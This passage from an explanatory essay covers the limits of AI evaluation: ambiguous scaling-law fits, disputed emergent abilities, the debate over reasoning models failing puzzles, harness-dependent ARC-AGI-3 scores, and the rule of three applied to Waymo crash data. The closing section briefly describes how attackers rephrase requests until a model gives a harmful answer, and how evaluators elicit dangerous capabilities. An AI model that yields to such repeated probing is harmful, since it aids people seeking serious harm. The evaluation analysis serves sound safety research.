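Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on four sets of real training runs. They fitted the formula in the standard way, searched for other values of the five constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest budget in the data. The computation needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times greater on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic one, depending on the dataset.

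Some of this spread came from the standard procedure, which missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But a better search doesn't remove the ambiguity. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei combined bounds with splitting, as the network verifiers do, but applied them to the possible values of the formula's five constants. This gives a band that provably contains the prediction of every nearly optimal fit within the range searched. The proof covers only the formula's predictions, so the next model's performance can still fall outside the band if the formula is wrong.

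Researchers don't agree on the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) combines the laws of 2020 and 2022 by raising the sum of the two penalties to a further power. At the scale of the largest current models, the best ratio of text to weights under this formula differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Developers who stay close to the measured range can largely ignore the difference, but the formulas are most valuable for predictions far outside that range.

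### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

People use language models for tasks such as translating a letter or adding up a bill, and a smooth fall in the loss doesn't have to mean smooth progress on these tasks. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning, where performance stayed at the level of guessing up to a certain scale and then rose well above it. If such emergent abilities are real, tests on small models may not predict what a large one can do.

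Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is $n$ tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is $p^n$.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully right | Hundred-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
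| 0.80 | 11% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every token is correct, a model whose accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly master ten-token answers. The jump disappears if we plot accuracy per token instead. The apparent jump comes later and is steeper for longer answers.

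The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A model that gets 90% of tokens right over many ten-token answers could get none of the answers fully right, if it makes one mistake in each, or 90% of them, if all its mistakes fall in a tenth of the answers. The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the answer, which may not be true if the model can notice and correct the mistake.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains many jumps, but the jumps can still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a user may care about the strict score. The argument also offers a way to predict jumps, by measuring smaller models' performance with a finer metric.

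This works only if the finer measure is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took copies of models saved during training and scored them on exam questions in several ways. One score was the probability the model assigned to the correct choice, which can rise gradually while the model's answer is still wrong. Even this score began to improve only once the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level. The paper therefore proposes defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Loss is predictable, but someone still has to find the threshold for each ability, and the obvious way is to train a model that crosses it.

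Researchers also disagree about what has emerged. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

### Variation between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, even though training begins from random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same run hundreds of times with different starting weights. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with few in between. Some networks had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers, and others had not.

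Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after. The chance of success rises steadily, but the most common result switches from failure to success. Someone who trains a single model at each size may see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. With different starting weights, the same experiment can produce a smooth curve.

This account combines parts of both views. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Networks that were too shallow never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did, so a jump in a single series of models is a poor guide to the minimum size an ability requires.

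Repeating full training runs of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a language model with half a billion weights, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. A model three times as large had no group near zero. This is weaker evidence than the addition results, because guessing also gives 25%, and the main difference between the groups was whether the model had learned to reply in the multiple-choice format.

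In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models trained from scratch, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every model at the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly during training, at a point that varied from run to run but came earlier on average in larger models.

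The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. So for these simple tasks, at least, something in the network does change suddenly, and we know roughly what it is. We don't yet know whether the same is true of an ability like planning in a far larger model.

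Sudden changes of this kind can occur while the loss changes smoothly, because the loss is an average over many different tokens and only a few of them depend on any one skill. If a model learns thousands of skills at different times, each jump barely changes the average, much as a city's electricity use changes smoothly although each lamp is either on or off.

Loss therefore remains much easier to predict than a given skill. Chinchilla achieved the lower loss its designers wanted and was better than Gopher overall, but it did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its overall MMLU score also exceeded expectations. In 2021, 73 forecasters had expected the best score to be about 63% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

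### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues treat scaling laws as a sign that a deeper theory, which they call learning mechanics, is coming. Many physical laws, such as Kepler's and Boyle's, also began as unexplained patterns in measurements. Empirical laws such as scaling laws are one of their five lines of evidence for the theory. The others are simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, a growing understanding of the settings that developers choose before training, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

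The simplest solvable networks have no nonlinear function between their layers. Under certain assumptions, we can calculate their whole course of training, which shows that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Theorists have found a way to describe infinitely wide networks whose internal features change during training, which fixes the main defect of an earlier description in which those features stayed the same. Image generators with quite different designs can also produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

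One of the empirical laws has a partial explanation that we can follow. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance of a single weight from its best value and $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,x_t$$

If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens when the curvature exceeds 20. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists have worked out that training doesn't break down at that point because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature. They can't yet explain why the curvature in realistic networks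 rises in the first place.

The clearest practical success is in choosing the learning rate. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that suits a small model can be wrong for a large one. Theorists studied the infinite-width limit and worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune a narrow model, which takes less compute, and use the same setting for a wide one. The theory strictly applies only as the width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

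All this work favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That seems reasonable, given that some generalization bounds grew while the error fell. But predicting the average gives no assurance about rare, dangerous answers.

Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who point out that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks that work well are recent, that far more researchers now study them, and that other sciences took decades too. Like LeCun's examples, this shows only that a theory may still be found. Other sceptics object that solvable networks are far too simple for us to learn about language models from them. The learning-rate result answers this objection well, because it shows that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole.

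Proponents of a theory of machine learning agree with critics that we need a theory of data, but say we need both. Other critics expect AI to understand itself before we do. Proponents reply that theory is already useful, that progress will more likely come from people working with AI, and that people who have to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow.

Theorists judge a theory of scaling by whether it can calculate the exponents in scaling laws before anyone measures them, and they concede that none yet does so reliably. Most proposed explanations derive the exponents from structure in the data, but the architecture and optimizer may affect them too. For now, a developer who changes the data, architecture or optimizer has to train another series of small models and fit the curve again.

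## Whether reasoning models reason

Developers can also improve a language model's answers without making it larger, by training it to write out its working first. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of working, which companies call "thinking", before its final answer. Most learn to do this through reinforcement learning. They score better than ordinary language models on many tests of mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they reason. The disagreement became a public row in June 2025, after a team at Apple reported that reasoning models broke down on simple puzzles.

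### Four puzzles that get harder

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks, because models may have seen the problems in training. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse. We would expect this if the older problems had leaked into the training data. So the team used four puzzles instead, which they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

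The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of $n$ discs, with the largest at the bottom, has to go from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disc at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Before she can move the largest disc, the other $n-1$ have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to end up on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves $M(n)$ is therefore

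$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{which gives} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

In Checker Jumping, two rows of $n$ checkers swap places along a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

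The team compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move. An answer didn't have to be the shortest solution, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

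On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. They wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but less as they neared the size where their scores fell to about zero, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

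Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Some press coverage went further, including a Wall Street Journal article titled "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon".

### Objections to the test

Lawsen (2025) replied on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited most of the writing to the language model Claude Opus. The clearest objection is that the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. A model that correctly pointed this out would have scored zero.

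Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers required. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, which is within the limit. Fifteen discs would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, so no model could have written out a full solution, even if it had a correct method for solving the puzzle.

A long solution also isn't necessarily difficult. In the Tower of Hanoi, every other move shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Solving the puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, but following this rule requires little insight. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that prints the fifteen-disc solution. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few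 trials for firm statistics.

The Blocks World instructions also didn't match the scoring. They required a solution with the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a much harder task than the one the team scored.

### The defence and the replications

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and argued that their main findings still held. The models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution, and at Hanoi with eight discs, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,600 tokens.

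Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that the models misjudged how much room they had and stopped early. Lawsen cites an output in which a model lists some moves and then writes that it will stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not illegal moves. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, when the model had written only about 500 tokens of the list.

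Other researchers tested the effect of length directly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. This is good evidence that the output limit does not explain the failures, although the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle right.

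They also had two copies of the model take turns, which went worse. The pair struggled with four or more discs, and in most trials made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

The River Crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those puzzles are long but simple, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor is always with her own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 trips. This routine doesn't work with a boat for three, and the model did worst with that boat and four or five pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

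### How newer models do

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported results for six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's, each arranged in levels of rising difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro coped with River Crossing at every level, while the other models often failed from the second level on. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro got further than the others, but every model had failed by the highest levels.

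These tests share a weakness with Apple's. Utsho and colleagues set the token limits high enough for the easier levels but did not raise them for the harder ones, so some of the failures on the harder levels may again have occurred because the models ran out of tokens.

Results on Blocks World are better. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds, and that the length of its working grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In that working, the model lists the blocks in the way of each goal block and then deals with them in order.

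These results count against the forecast people drew from the Apple paper, that reasoning models had reached a limit. They do not settle why the 2025 models failed. Newer models might do better because they have a more general method, make fewer slips, or have seen more of these puzzles, which became famous in 2025. Most of the newer models still have a breaking point at which they suddenly fail. None of these results includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

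### From performance to competence

People on both sides often treated three claims as the same: that the models fail at these puzzles, that they lack a general procedure for solving them, and that they do not reason.

The evidence that reasoning models fail is good, as long as we state the conditions. The models Apple tested could not reliably write out every move of an eight-disc puzzle without tools, and better results from later models would not change that finding.

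To claim that a model lacks a general procedure, we have to infer its competence from its performance. Performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence is what they are able to do. A person who tries to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head will probably get the wrong answer even if she knows the method. We can test whether she knows it by giving her pencil and paper.

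Lawsen tried something like this by asking for a program. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools, and compare it to letting a student use software in an integration exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands integration. But Lawsen's models had to write the program themselves, which is more like asking the student to describe the method. A better reply to Lawsen is that a model may have memorized a program, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, as Shojaee and colleagues also point out.

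The researchers' best evidence is that the models failed at about the same point even with the algorithm in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this may be only because the models had already learned the algorithm. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the Checker Jumping algorithm they supplied is a search that tries each possible move in turn and goes back whenever it reaches a dead end, so a model can't follow it like a list of instructions. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that the models cannot carry out steps they are given.

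Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on brittle shortcuts, because they expect a real algorithm to get worse gradually. But errors accumulate over a long solution. A model that got each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five discs in about 73% of attempts, and with eight discs in only about 8%. A sudden collapse could therefore come from brittle shortcuts or from a real algorithm carried out with occasional errors.

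The position of the first mistake is more informative. If the models made mistakes at a constant rate, the first would come at about the same move however many discs there were. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. It also solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs. With randomness, it solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time. These findings fit better with a model that has learned parts of a method from examples than with one that applies the same procedure at every size.

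A model can do much more with a different set-up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completes a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of a million steps without a mistake. In its sample responses, the model receives the current position, the previous move and a simple rule for choosing the next one, and works out a single move. Another study of long puzzles, *LEAD* (2026), calls this approach atomic decomposition. The flawless run shows that a model can carry out the steps when the system around it divides up the work. It is not evidence that the model could find the rule itself or keep track of the whole puzzle in one long answer.

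Whether the models reason depends on what "reason" means. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from the starting position to the goal. By this definition, a ten-line program that prints Hanoi solutions reasons perfectly, while a person who makes one slip in 1,023 moves has failed to reason. Most people would say that the person reasons and the program doesn't, so for them the score on a long Hanoi puzzle can't settle whether a model reasons.

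This is a problem of construct validity. A puzzle score that measures reasoning shouldn't depend much on things that have little to do with reasoning, such as the length of the answer or how often the puzzle appears on the web. It should also roughly agree with other tests of reasoning. But the models in the 2026 study ranked differently from one puzzle to the next. GPT-5 Pro was best at satisfying long lists of logical conditions, yet it failed at a level of the Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning and warn against comparing difficulty across them. The weakness is common, since most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed also lack a widely agreed definition of what they measure.

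### One model, two scores

Puzzles that no model could have memorized would help test whether models reason. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, people can solve all of the games. The foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra that day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

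Both figures measure the model's performance against a human baseline for the number of actions, so wasted moves lower the score. Neither figure is the share of games the model solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls, among other things, what information the model receives and retains. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary.

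OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize then measured an even larger difference for Astra.

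| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depends heavily on how much reasoning the testers allow in the Standard harness, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own memory features. Astra scored 34 points more with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. Astra evidently can work out many of these games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, but we might conclude that it can't if we had only the Standard results. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities have to avoid the same mistake, so they put effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance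 out of it.

ARC Prize nevertheless treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface in the Standard harness. Each model receives all the information it needs to solve the game and has to decide for itself what to write down. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions. The 99.9% measures how well Astra does with the features OpenAI built for it. If two companies' models each used their own company's features, we couldn't tell how much of any difference between their scores came from the models.

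Measuring progress between models requires scores from the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the technology news site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gain from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

Still, an identical interface can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products allow this, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in use. The comparison with people is also unequal, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking but had no scratch pad, while a model in the Standard harness has notes but loses its private reasoning.

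The claim that Astra has caught up with people also depends on the more generous harness. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but does not mention the harness.

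A third harness let Astra write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers, planners and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize counts these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. Lawsen's short program for the Tower of Hanoi also raised the question of how to credit a model that solves a puzzle by writing code, but Astra had to work out the rules of the game before it could write a program to play it.

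Good scores on unfamiliar games are better evidence of a general ability than the Hanoi results, because a model can't recall the solution. But the scores only cover games with a fixed goal, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few of the tasks that people do at work are like that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it.

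## Showing that a rare failure will not happen

A high score on an unfamiliar game shows that a model can play it, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different harness might have raised the score, as happened with Astra. Claims about failures have the same asymmetry. One transcript of a dangerous answer proves that a chatbot can give one, but proving that it never will would require covering every request that anyone might make. A certificate can cover every case for some small networks and narrow sets of inputs. For everything else, people mostly rely on a record of trials without a failure, and they need to know how much evidence such a record provides.

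### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is about 5%, so a system that fails once in a hundred trials would still produce a clean record of 300 about one time in twenty. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves room for, we set the chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

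$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, $n$ trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what we had reason to believe before the trials, so it need not be 95%.

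The rule makes rare failures expensive to exclude. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

Drug researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has a certain side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a drug look worse than it is. In a trial of 300 patients, it puts the upper limit on the risk at 1%, even if the side effect affects only one patient in 100,000. When a trial found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If the researchers never asked about headaches, a record without headaches is no evidence that the drug doesn't cause them, however many people took it.

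### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

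A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even cars twice as safe as people would usually fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as people would have three deaths on average over that distance. Cars twice as safe would average 1.5, and would have none only about 22% of the time. A single death wouldn't show that the cars were worse than people, but it would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

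Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take far more miles. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at 95% confidence. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not establish the death rate by test-driving before putting the cars into public use.

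Injuries are far more common than deaths, so testing a claim about injuries takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first test would require 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, and the second would require 161 million miles. Driverless taxis have now covered distances of this size.

### What the driverless record shows

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

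| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says the reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. A true average of nearly 9 could plausibly produce a count of 3 by chance, but 9 would still be about 85% below the human figure. The count might also rise a little, because Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this row and can't always get one in time.

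These are a company's figures about its own product, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles.

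The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. For most of that period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of their crashes. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, which is enough to support the overall result but not a separate result for every city. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

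### Which human drivers to compare with

All these percentages depend on the human baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would make the same cars look much better or much worse depending on where they drive. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars spend most time. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, because nobody has hourly figures for how far people drive.

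A crash rate also depends on whether we count crashes or the drivers involved in them. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own cars, so it has to compare them with the second figure. Anyone who used the first would conclude that a fleet as safe as human drivers crashed twice as often as they do.

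The average human crash rate also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes it the right baseline for estimating how crashes in a city would change if driverless taxis replaced some of the traffic, but it is too easy to beat when a sober, careful person is deciding whether to take one instead of driving. Waymo says that a crash rate for alert, sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

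Differences in car age are easier to account for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models with modern safety equipment, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

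Another possible explanation is that a driverless taxi is often empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes severe enough for a fair comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But this gap is in how harmful crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the result.

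Jang's study also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The driverless car's ratio would make it look safer than it is if other vehicles were hitting it because it braked abruptly, but Jang found no sign of that in the rear-end data.

### What remains open on the road

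There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets. Nobody can yet make this comparison for its competitors because, as IIHS points out, they don't publish their mileage. The result also doesn't cover snow or freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads mapped beforehand.

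Waymo's death rate is still an open question. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but the RAND figure applies only if nobody dies. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The human benchmark also changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better vehicles.

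People would also have to agree on which deaths to count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would presumably count against its cars, although a perfect driver might not have prevented it. Other crashes are left out, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash, in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

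A good average can also hide a particular fault. Waymo's cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, and in November 2025 the company finished installing a software fix. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo had reported no collisions in these incidents, so they would not appear in any of the crash rates above.

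The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial, but a software update may change it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. If an update could introduce a new and deadly fault, only the miles driven since that update would be direct evidence about the fault, so the count would have to restart from zero.

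### Why tests of language models are weaker evidence

Miles driven with passengers aboard show how a self-driving car performs in real use, but a developer who wants to know whether a language model will ever help someone do serious harm usually has to rely on tests before release. If those tests find no failures, the result is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases we care about, but testers write their own questions. They often choose difficult ones, so the limit may be too high for ordinary users. They can also miss a whole kind of request. The trials may not be independent either. If 300 questions are slight variations on ten ideas, and the model treats all the variations alike, the testers have in effect run only ten trials. With no failures in ten trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, compared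 with 1% for 300 independent trials.

A failure rate is also the wrong measure when someone is searching for a failure rather than meeting one by chance. An attacker can keep changing a request until something works, so the question is whether any request he could try would succeed.

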